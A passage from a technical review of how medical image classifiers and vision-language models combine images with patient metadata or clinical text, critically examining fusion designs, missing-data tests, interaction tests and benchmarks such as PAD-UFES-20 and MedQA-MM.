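They also tried two earlier remedies. The one from *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022), which shrinks the training steps of whichever branch is ahead, reached 0.835. Gradient-Blending reached 0.837, so most of the improvement did not depend on the particular remedy. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes another variant, which randomly drops features from the leading input. Averaging two separately trained models would be a useful further comparison, because they cannot compete during training.

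Clinical notes are far more informative than age and sex, because the person writing the notes has often examined the eye. The glaucoma result shows that competition can be severe in a medical model, but the arithmetic above suggests a much smaller effect for a few demographic fields.

### Concatenation, MetaBlock and residual gating

The simplest design is concatenation, which places the metadata beside the image features and passes the combined list to a final classifier. If that classifier is a single linear layer, the result is exactly the sum in the formula above. With more layers, the network can also learn that an image feature means different things in patients of different ages.

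Concatenation does not always favour the metadata. *AMF-MedIT* (2025) describes networks that represented the image with 2,048 numbers and the tabular data with 64, and attributes their poor results to this imbalance. In such a network, the metadata may contribute too little, even if a model could easily learn from them alone.

MetaBlock, a design for classifying skin lesions, uses the patient's metadata to adjust the image features. It can amplify a feature that matters for that patient and nearly remove another. This lets the image and metadata interact, but a misleading record can also suppress useful information from the image.

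Residual gating keeps the image features intact and adds a correction. In the version by Barua and colleagues, the combined features are

h = h_image + g × h_metadata,

where each entry of the gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on both inputs. Zhuo and colleagues apply a similar correction to the scores for each diagnosis. All their corrections start at zero, so the network begins as an image-only model.

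Both groups compared these designs on PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian smartphone photographs, with these balanced accuracies:

| Input or design | Barua and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 62.8% | – |
| Image only | 67.3% | 61.5% |
| Concatenation | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| MetaBlock | 75.8% | 67.5% |
| Residual design | 82.1% | 70.1% |

Concatenation gained almost 12 points in one study and nothing in the other, where plain accuracy fell from 64.9% to 62.9%. The number of metadata fields probably doesn't explain the difference. Barua and colleagues used 21 fields and Zhuo and colleagues used ten, but Zhuo and colleagues' residual design did about equally well with all 21. Barua and colleagues also passed the metadata through a separate network before combining them with the image, and they used a larger image network. Either difference could matter more than whether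 a design is called concatenation.

The residual design's lead is also uncertain. Barua and colleagues' test set contains only eight melanomas, so each one changes balanced accuracy over six diagnoses by 2.1 points. In both papers, the design that came first was the one the paper proposed, and it may have been tuned more carefully than the others. There is better evidence that metadata helps in general. *Joint-Individual Fusion Structure with Fusion Attention Module for Multi-Modal Skin Cancer Classification* (2023) reports an average rise from 67.0% to 77.2% across five image networks on the same collection, although some of any gain there may come from blank metadata fields, which are associated with benign lesions.

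Zhuo and colleagues also protect the image branch with an extra loss on its own prediction, weighted at 0.3. In the numerical example, this more than doubles the error signal, from 0.12 to 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.27. But because the extra loss makes the branch predict without the record, it again rewards the branch for detecting age in the photograph. The paper does not discuss this drawback.

### PRISM and evidence that counts twice

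*PRISM* avoids competition by training the image network first. It treats the network's output as a prior, the probability of each diagnosis before using the patient's record. It then multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the patient's age under that diagnosis, rescales the results to add up to 1, and repeats this for each further field. If a field is missing, PRISM skips it, and with no record it returns the image network's prediction.

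On PAD-UFES-20, adding metadata raised the balanced accuracy of the best image network from 67.7% to 77.2%. The share of melanomas it found rose from 75% to 90%, or about eight more of the 52 melanoma photographs. The same network gained only 2.0 points on the enlarged collection from the same programme, where many more metadata answers were missing.

The method assumes that, once the diagnosis is known, the image says nothing about the fields. That assumption fails if the network has read the patient's age from the skin. The correct update is

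P(diagnosis | image, age) ∝ P(diagnosis | image) × P(age | diagnosis, image),

but PRISM uses P(age | diagnosis) for the last factor. Suppose cancers and benign lesions are equally common, and an age of 75 is three times as common among patients with cancer. A network that recognises nothing in the photograph except the patient's age would correctly give odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% risk. PRISM would multiply the odds by three again when it received the recorded age, and report 90%, which is the same double counting as in the hip fracture example.

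On MILK10k, a collection of paired skin photographs, PRISM leaves out descriptions of visible features such as blood vessels, because including them would count the same visual evidence twice. It keeps age, sex, skin tone and the lesion's location, even though skin tone is visible in a photograph and a network may partly infer age, sex and location from the image.

Their calibration results are mixed. On the enlarged Brazilian collection, the best image network's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points. With metadata, all four networks they tested were overconfident, with gaps of 5.2 to 6.6 points. Double counting evidence that appears in both the image and the metadata would produce this, but so could double counting evidence shared by related metadata fields, such as bleeding and growth. On MILK10k, where the image networks were less well calibrated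 without metadata, adding it mostly reduced the gap.

To correct overconfidence, the researchers scale down PRISM's confidence by an amount that depends on the number of fields. This can make the average confidence accurate, but it weakens the evidence from the image and from every field by the same factor, so age would still have too much influence compared with the lesion.

A more direct correction lets the likelihood of each field depend on the image network's prediction as well as on the diagnosis. The PRISM team tested an earlier Bayesian network of this kind, and its balanced accuracy on PAD-UFES-20 was lower, at 73.0% compared with 77.2%. They attribute this to the need to estimate many extra quantities from few patients. A jointly trained network can make the correction more simply, by giving recorded age a smaller or even negative weight if the image branch already exaggerates the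 effect of age.

### When metadata are missing or unhelpful

Removing the metadata from a trained multimodal model's input shows whether the model depends on it. The result is easier to interpret when compared with that of a separate image-only model. If the multimodal model does worse without metadata than the image-only model, joint training may have weakened its image branch, or inputs without metadata may be unlike anything in its training data.

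Results for MetaBlock show that adding metadata can help or hurt a model. According to Barua and colleagues, the original design improved balanced accuracy on PAD-UFES-20 by at least 8.2 points over image-only models, across five image networks. A later version, MetaBlock-SE, which converted the metadata into sentences, did worse than image-only models when more than half of the fields were missing. Its developers had trained a separate model for each level of missingness, so unfamiliarity with missing fields can't fully explain the drop. The PRISM researchers suggest that a record full of "unknown" entries produces meaningless adjustments that corrupt the image features.

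They also withheld fields from several models trained on the full records, then restored the fields one by one. With only a few fields, the attention-based models did worse than the image network alone, apparently because they had learned to depend on combinations of fields. Every training record included an age, so the models had never seen the code for a missing one. To check whether this unfamiliar code was the cause, the researchers repeated the test with age supplied first. The models still did worse, although they had often seen records without the other numerical fields, the lesion's diameters.

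Residual gating was supposed to prevent this kind of failure, but it did not in Barua and colleagues' experiments. Without metadata, the small residual network that they trained on unmasked records scored 43.5%, far below the 67.3% of their image-only model. They argue that missing metadata would contribute nothing but do no harm, since the gate leaves the image features unchanged. But an added correction can cancel part of the image signal just as a multiplier can, and the final classifier may have learned to rely on the correction.

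A brain-imaging model was much less sensitive to missing age and sex data. Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Eigengap*, trained it to match MRI scans with captions that gave the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. When they masked age and sex at test time, the average AUC over Alzheimer's disease, stroke and healthy controls fell only from 0.927 to 0.910. The AUC for controls fell from 0.879 to 0.830, while the AUC for stroke barely changed.

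Dhinagar and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the scans and not on demographic patterns. Their test supports the claim about scans better than the claim about demographic patterns. Masking removed the written age but left every sign of age in the scan, and training on captions that state an age rewards a model for recognising those signs. The stroke scans also came from a different collection from the Alzheimer's scans, so traces of the scanner may have helped the model.

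Weak results for an image can have causes other than competition. In *The Multimodal Paradox* (2025), Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. They got an AUC of 0.908 from arrival records alone and 0.513 from chest X-rays alone. But they had first used a language model to turn each X-ray into a written report, so the classifier never received the image. Scores rose when they trained on more kinds of data and fell when they hid some at test time.

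Sometimes adding metadata makes a model worse even when none of the metadata are missing. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Risk Prioritization*, Carvalho, Morgado and colleagues (2021) used 3,427 referrals from the Portuguese health service. When they concatenated age and sex with the image features to choose among 13 diagnoses, most scores fell slightly. When they trained networks to assign an appointment priority instead, adding age and sex lowered every score by at least 10%.

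Carvalho and colleagues suggest that age and sex may be too little information, since earlier studies also included the lesion's location, size or elevation. That could explain why accuracy did not rise, but not why it fell. The comparison also favoured the image-only diagnosis models, because the researchers had used image-only results on the same test set to choose how tightly to crop the photographs and in what order to introduce the diagnoses. Some rare diagnoses had fewer than 50 training examples, so small changes in training could have had large effects.

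### Testing for real interaction

A model may use both the image and the metadata without learning how they interact. For example, it could add some risk for an older patient and some for an irregular lesion, but never learn that the same irregularity means something different at age 20 than at age 70.

Shuffling the metadata among patients tests whether a model uses them. Each image keeps its diagnosis but gets another patient's record. A drop in accuracy, like the 0.95 points that Ocak and Çatak found for bone tumours, means the model relied on having the right record. A purely additive model would show such a drop too, so shuffling can't establish that the model learned an interaction between image and metadata. Shuffling also creates impossible patients, such as an 80-year-old with a child's growing bones, and a model may respond to these unpredictably.

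Hessel and Lee's *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) provides a more specific test, which replaces a trained model with the closest additive one and checks whether accuracy falls. Researchers first use the trained model to score every image with every record. A patient's additive score is the average score of their image over all records, plus the average score of their record over all images, minus the average of all the scores.

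Suppose a network gives a score of 4 to a suspicious image from an older patient and 0 to the other three combinations:

| Image and patient | Network's score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, older | 4 | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 |
| Suspicious, younger | 0 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| Ordinary, older | 0 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Ordinary, younger | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The network's formula contains an interaction, but it doesn't affect the decisions, because both versions flag only the first patient at a threshold of 2. If the network also gave a score of 4 to an ordinary image from a younger patient, the additive score would be 2 for all four combinations, so it could no longer separate them.

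This test would require 117,649 combined scores for the 343 test photographs in Barua and colleagues' study. It would take little compute, because the image branch has to process each photograph only once. Papers on medical images and metadata seldom use the test, although many propose attention-based designs whose main supposed advantage over concatenation is that they capture interactions between the two.

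A model can perform well without showing interaction. The age-corrected scan rule in the last section did much better than the scan alone, even though it is purely additive, since it subtracts the same amount from every older patient's scan measurement.

### Hiding metadata during training

Modality dropout hides one input at random during training, so the network must use the other. Hiding the metadata half the time raises the average weight change in the earlier example from 0.012 to 0.031. *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout for Disease Detection* (2025) replaces a missing input with a learned placeholder, and the resulting models can work from a CT scan alone. Dropout cannot make an image add information if the table already contains it. In one of the paper's datasets, the table held shape measurements, and adding the scan improved cancer prediction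 very little.

Real records usually lack some fields and not others. Barua and colleagues therefore hid individual fields, drawing a new availability rate between 0 and 100% for each training example. They combined this with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns partly from the correct diagnosis and partly from the probabilities given by a larger "teacher". The teacher always saw the whole record. These are the students' balanced accuracies on PAD-UFES-20:

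| How the student trained | No fields | 40% of fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 48.7% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| Complete records, with teacher | 43.5% | 67.5% | 80.1% |
| Masked records | 67.5% | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| Masked records, with teacher | 70.6% | 74.3% | 78.4% |

Masking accounts for most of the improvement when fields are missing. It lowers accuracy on complete records by 3.8 points without a teacher and 1.7 points with one, which seems acceptable in a clinic where forms are often incomplete. Random masking also blanks some fields in cancer records, so it should weaken the association between blanks and benign lesions. The teacher adds a further 3 to 5 points to the masked student, but this gain is less certain because the test set has only eight melanomas.

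The masked student also scored higher from the photograph alone when it had a teacher. It may have learned to recognize the disease better, but the teacher's probabilities also partly reflect the patient's age and other recorded facts. A student without access to the record can match those probabilities more closely by inferring the same facts from the photograph. Distillation could therefore strengthen the student's reliance on such inferences, which supplying age directly might have reduced. Barua and colleagues could check this by comparing the masked students trained with and without a teacher on cancers and benign lesions from patients of similar age, with all the metadata hidden.

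## Vision-language models given patient text

The classifiers in the last section learned from one dataset's labelled cases how a patient's record relates to the diagnosis. A vision-language model has usually learned this already, through training on a vast range of text and images. A user types the patient's age, history or test results into a prompt, attaches the image and asks for a diagnosis.

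A metadata-only model trained on PAD-UFES-20 can learn that blank fields go with benign lesions. A prompted vision-language model that has never seen the dataset's labels can't learn this, but its answers may well draw on the fact that glaucoma becomes more common with age. A high text-only score from such a model therefore mostly reflects general medical knowledge and clues in the wording, rather than one hospital's habits.

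The text also tends to contain much more than patient metadata. Besides age and sex, a prompt may include a clinical history with symptoms, test results or even a radiologist's description of the image. In a multiple-choice test it also includes the answer options, and their wording can reveal the answer. A text-only score can't be compared with the metadata-only scores in earlier sections until we know which of these the model received.

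### Exam questions without the image

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, removed parts of 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical collections, including the image quizzes of two leading journals. Random guessing would be right 22.1% of the time. The first row below is the average that the paper reports for 13 open-model configurations, and the others are OpenAI models of increasing size:

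| Model | Options only | Question and options | Image and options | Everything | Added by the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 open configurations | 29.7% | 54.0% | 43.8% | 62.6% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.8% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 44.1% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.6% | 54.2% | 40.7% | 60.6% | 6.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 61.6% | 52.3% | 73.3% | 11.7 points |

The averages in the first row are uncertain because they don't match the paper's individual scores for 13 open models, which average only 52.4% with all inputs and 46.5% without the image. The two sets of averages can't come from the same runs, but in both, the models keep more than 85% of their accuracy without the image.

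Among the OpenAI models, the strongest gained the most from the image. Knowing more medicine helps a model guess from the patient's history, but in this comparison the ability to use the image improved more.

The options alone are informative partly because people who write exam questions often make the right answer longer and more precise than the wrong ones. In 306 such questions, the researchers lengthened one or two wrong options without changing their meaning, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The models switched mainly to the lengthened options, as expected if they had been relying on length.

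Yes-or-no questions can have a similar weakness. In SLAKE, a collection of questions about medical images, the training answers to whether an image shows abnormalities are "yes" 59 times as often as "no", according to *A Causal Approach to Mitigate Modality Preference Bias* (2025). A model trained on these answers could always answer "yes", without using the image, and be right 98% of the time.

These results show little about the effect of demographic facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested some of these facts separately by deleting or neutralising details such as ethnicity, occupation and housing in 302 questions. For each of four model families, the average change in accuracy was between a loss of 1.3 points and a gain of 0.3. The edits mostly left the patient's age in place, so its contribution is unknown.

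A demographic detail can still change an individual answer. In one question, GPT-5.4-mini correctly diagnosed a parasitic liver cyst from the text. When the researchers added that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter, its answer changed to an amoebic abscess, with the explanation that Spanish speakers often come from areas where the amoeba is common. The researchers chose this example for its clear effect, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

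### How the 1,000 harder questions were chosen

The researchers then assembled a set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, meant to be harder to answer without the image. They started with 4,432 questions from three of the six collections, checked that the images were available, and scored each question for difficulty and dependence on the image. They also repaired or removed questions with known clues. On the resulting set, the models' accuracy was 5.2% with text only and 12.3% with options only.

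The 5.2% score must result largely from how the researchers selected the questions. Most of these questions have four or five options, so random guessing would score at least 20%. Removing clues can lower a model's score towards that level, but shouldn't lower it to about a quarter of it. Unusable answers counted as wrong, but they made up only about 2% of predictions in the wider audit. One would expect such a low score if the researchers had mostly kept questions that similar models got wrong without the image. The paper doesn't give the exact scoring rule, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

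Suppose a model picks the wrong option in 80 of 100 questions when it has only the text. If the researchers keep those 80, the same model will score 0% on them without the image, even if a doctor could answer half of them from the patient's history. A fairer test would use models that were not used to select the questions and are not similar to any that were.

Selecting hard questions also raises the share of faulty ones. With all inputs, the models answered only 26.6% of the set correctly, slightly less than the 28.5% they got right with the question text removed. Three medical experts examined 70 errors and attributed 29 mainly to the question or its data. The set may well contain many questions that require the image, but the text-only score isn't enough to establish that.

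### Test results and reports as text

*MedQA-MM* uses exam questions, but in *Why Text Prevails*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models real patient data. One task was to classify people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or demented. GPT-4o classified 80.1% of them correctly from text alone, 12.8% from brain scans alone and 83.1% from both.

The text consisted of the patients' psychological and cognitive test results. Doctors diagnose dementia largely from such tests, so the model received something close to the diagnosis, as NeuroNet-AD did with its dementia rating. The model also received three small slices of each MRI instead of the full three-dimensional scan.

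The 12.8% is also a poor measure of how well GPT-4o could interpret the scans. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. LLaVA-Next, an unrelated open model, had the same score to two decimal places, as would happen if both models gave the same answer for every scan. When the researchers added three labelled examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's score from scans alone rose to 57.3%.

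In the second task, models had to list which of 14 conditions were present in a chest X-ray. The text described findings from the same X-ray, so the task compared an expert's reading of the image with the model's own. GPT-4o got the whole list right for 46% of patients from text, 38% from the X-ray and 41% from both. With 200 X-rays, the five-point gap between text alone and both inputs could be due to chance. One model, InstructBLIP, did much better from the X-ray (43.5%) than from the text (15%).

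The abstract's statement that text-only reasoning "consistently outperforms" the alternatives is therefore too strong, and neither task shows that patient metadata beat an image.

Making the text contradict the image measures the text's influence more directly. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) paired images with text from patients with the opposite diagnosis. They tested six open models on chest X-rays with radiology reports and on eye scans with clinical notes. Swapping the text harmed performance far more than swapping the image. For two models, Qwen-2 VL and LLaVA 1.5, the rate at which right answers became wrong exceeded 0.60 on the chest X-rays.

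A wrong report can thus override the image in these models' answers. But a radiology report normally states what a specialist saw in the image, so a person who couldn't see the image well would reasonably trust it too. The result shows a risk from mixed-up files and incorrect reports. It doesn't show whether a wrong age would have a similar effect.

### Skin photographs and the mention of a scan

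Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, came closer to testing structured metadata. They gave three commercial models photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, with and without a record of age group, sex, skin type, location, symptoms, duration and what type of condition the patient thought it was. The table shows how often at least one of a model's suggested diagnoses matched a diagnosis from either of two dermatologists. For a third dermatologist, the figure was 74.4%.

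| Model | Photographs only | Photographs and record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 53.0% |

Adding the patient record improved Claude's results and worsened Gemini's on all four of the study's measures. GPT-4o-mini improved on three of the four. The measures are all calculated from the same predictions, so their agreement adds little evidence. The study also had only 78 cases, and Gemini's loss in the table amounts to about three patients and Claude's gain to about six.

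Some of Claude's gain may also come from how it worded its diagnoses. The scoring program counted a diagnosis as wrong if it couldn't match the name to the dataset's list, which happened to about a tenth of Claude's diagnoses from photographs alone. If the record led Claude to use more standard names, its score would rise even if its diagnoses were no better. Dolphin and Knowles did not test the record without the photographs, so it is unknown how much the photographs add.

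Text can change a prediction without adding a fact about the patient. In *Prompts Without Evidence* (Vu and Balloccu, 2026), 12 open models had to use clinical records to distinguish 701 people with depression from 1,071 healthy people. The researchers removed obvious giveaways, such as suicidal thoughts, from the records. They then told the models that MRI data were available, but supplied none. This raised the F1 score of the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 0.153 to 0.728. A false mention of functional MRI raised it to 0.702, while an irrelevant remark about the weather lowered it to 0.056.

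Mentioning MRI probably made the model more likely to predict depression in general, since its average predicted probability rose among healthy people as well as patients. Assuming that F1 refers to the patients, a program that called everyone depressed would score 0.57, so much of the increase in F1 requires no ability to tell the groups apart. The rest of the increase shows that the model could use the clinical record once it stopped predicting "healthy" nearly every time.

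On a second dataset, about cognitive decline, the same mention raised the model's F1 from 0.262 to 0.589, barely above the 0.53 obtained by labeling every patient impaired. AUCs would show whether the mention improved how the model ranked patients or only shifted its decision threshold.

Real scans added little, since performance largely held up when Vu and Balloccu replaced them with an unrelated picture, such as a photograph of a dog. Mentioning MRI in the prompt barely affected larger models. But a study that compared a small model with and without scans, and changed the prompt to match, could easily credit the scans with an improvement that came from the word "MRI".

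### Changing the X-ray and keeping the question

As with the older partial-input baselines, a text-only score doesn't show whether a model uses the image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models use the image by asking 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Each question named a finding or quoted a sentence from a report, and the models received no other text.

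For questions about a finding, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient who had either the same label for that finding or the opposite one. They then looked at the questions each model had originally answered correctly. A perfect reader would keep every answer after a same-label swap and change every answer after an opposite-label swap. A model that ignores the image would never change its answer.

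| Model | Changed after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier, image only | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the finding had changed, so they depended on something in the image other than the finding. The other four models used the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern for every model on X-rays from a second hospital collection, CheXpert.

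When the finding was reversed, the three vision-language models that used the image still gave the same answer in about half of the cases they had first answered correctly. Much of this failure to change may come from poor reading of X-rays rather than from the text, because the image-only classifier, which was given no question, also kept 40% of its answers. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the systems were right 50% to 73% of the time, while two radiologists scored 82% and 86%.

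Removing the image is a less reliable test than swapping it, because the result depends on how a model responds without an image. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers without an X-ray, but it answered "no" to every question about a finding when given a photograph of a cat instead. The first result alone might suggest that the model hardly relies on the X-ray. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer at all without an image.

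Training can also make a model depend less on the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a model trained with rewards for correct answers to questions about medical images. Its accuracy rose to 58.8%, but the share of its answers that changed when it was given a different image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. As in the joint training of fusion classifiers, when the text is enough to produce correct answers, training does less to teach the model to use the image.

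The percentages here may understate how much later models use the image, because stronger models gained more from images in *MedQA-MM* and reacted less to the mention of MRI in Vu and Balloccu's study. The X-ray study tested only open models, including Gemma 4, MedGemma 1.5 and Mistral Small 4. *MedQA-MM* tested GPT-5.4 but not the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used to edit questions and judge errors.

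### Solvable benchmarks and models that ignore images

The X-ray study also shows that a model can use images even when a benchmark can be solved without them. In one block of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received no images, scored 91.8% on this block, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B did with the X-rays. These questions can't measure how well a model reads X-rays, but the swaps show that Gemma does use the image.

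On 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, MedGemma-27B-text scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% for always answering "no", so these questions did require the image. LLaVA-Med-7B still did not use it. A text-only test can identify questions that are answerable without the image, but checking whether a model uses the image requires changing it.

Neither test shows which part of the image a model uses. In the swaps, the new X-ray often differed from the old one in projection view as well as in the finding. For the four systems that used the image, the share of answers that changed was 23 to 42 percentage points higher after opposite-label swaps than after same-label swaps. Among questions where all three X-rays had the same view, the difference was only 16 to 34 points. Those questions may have been harder for other reasons, but some of the apparent skill at recognising disease may have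 come from recognising the projection view.
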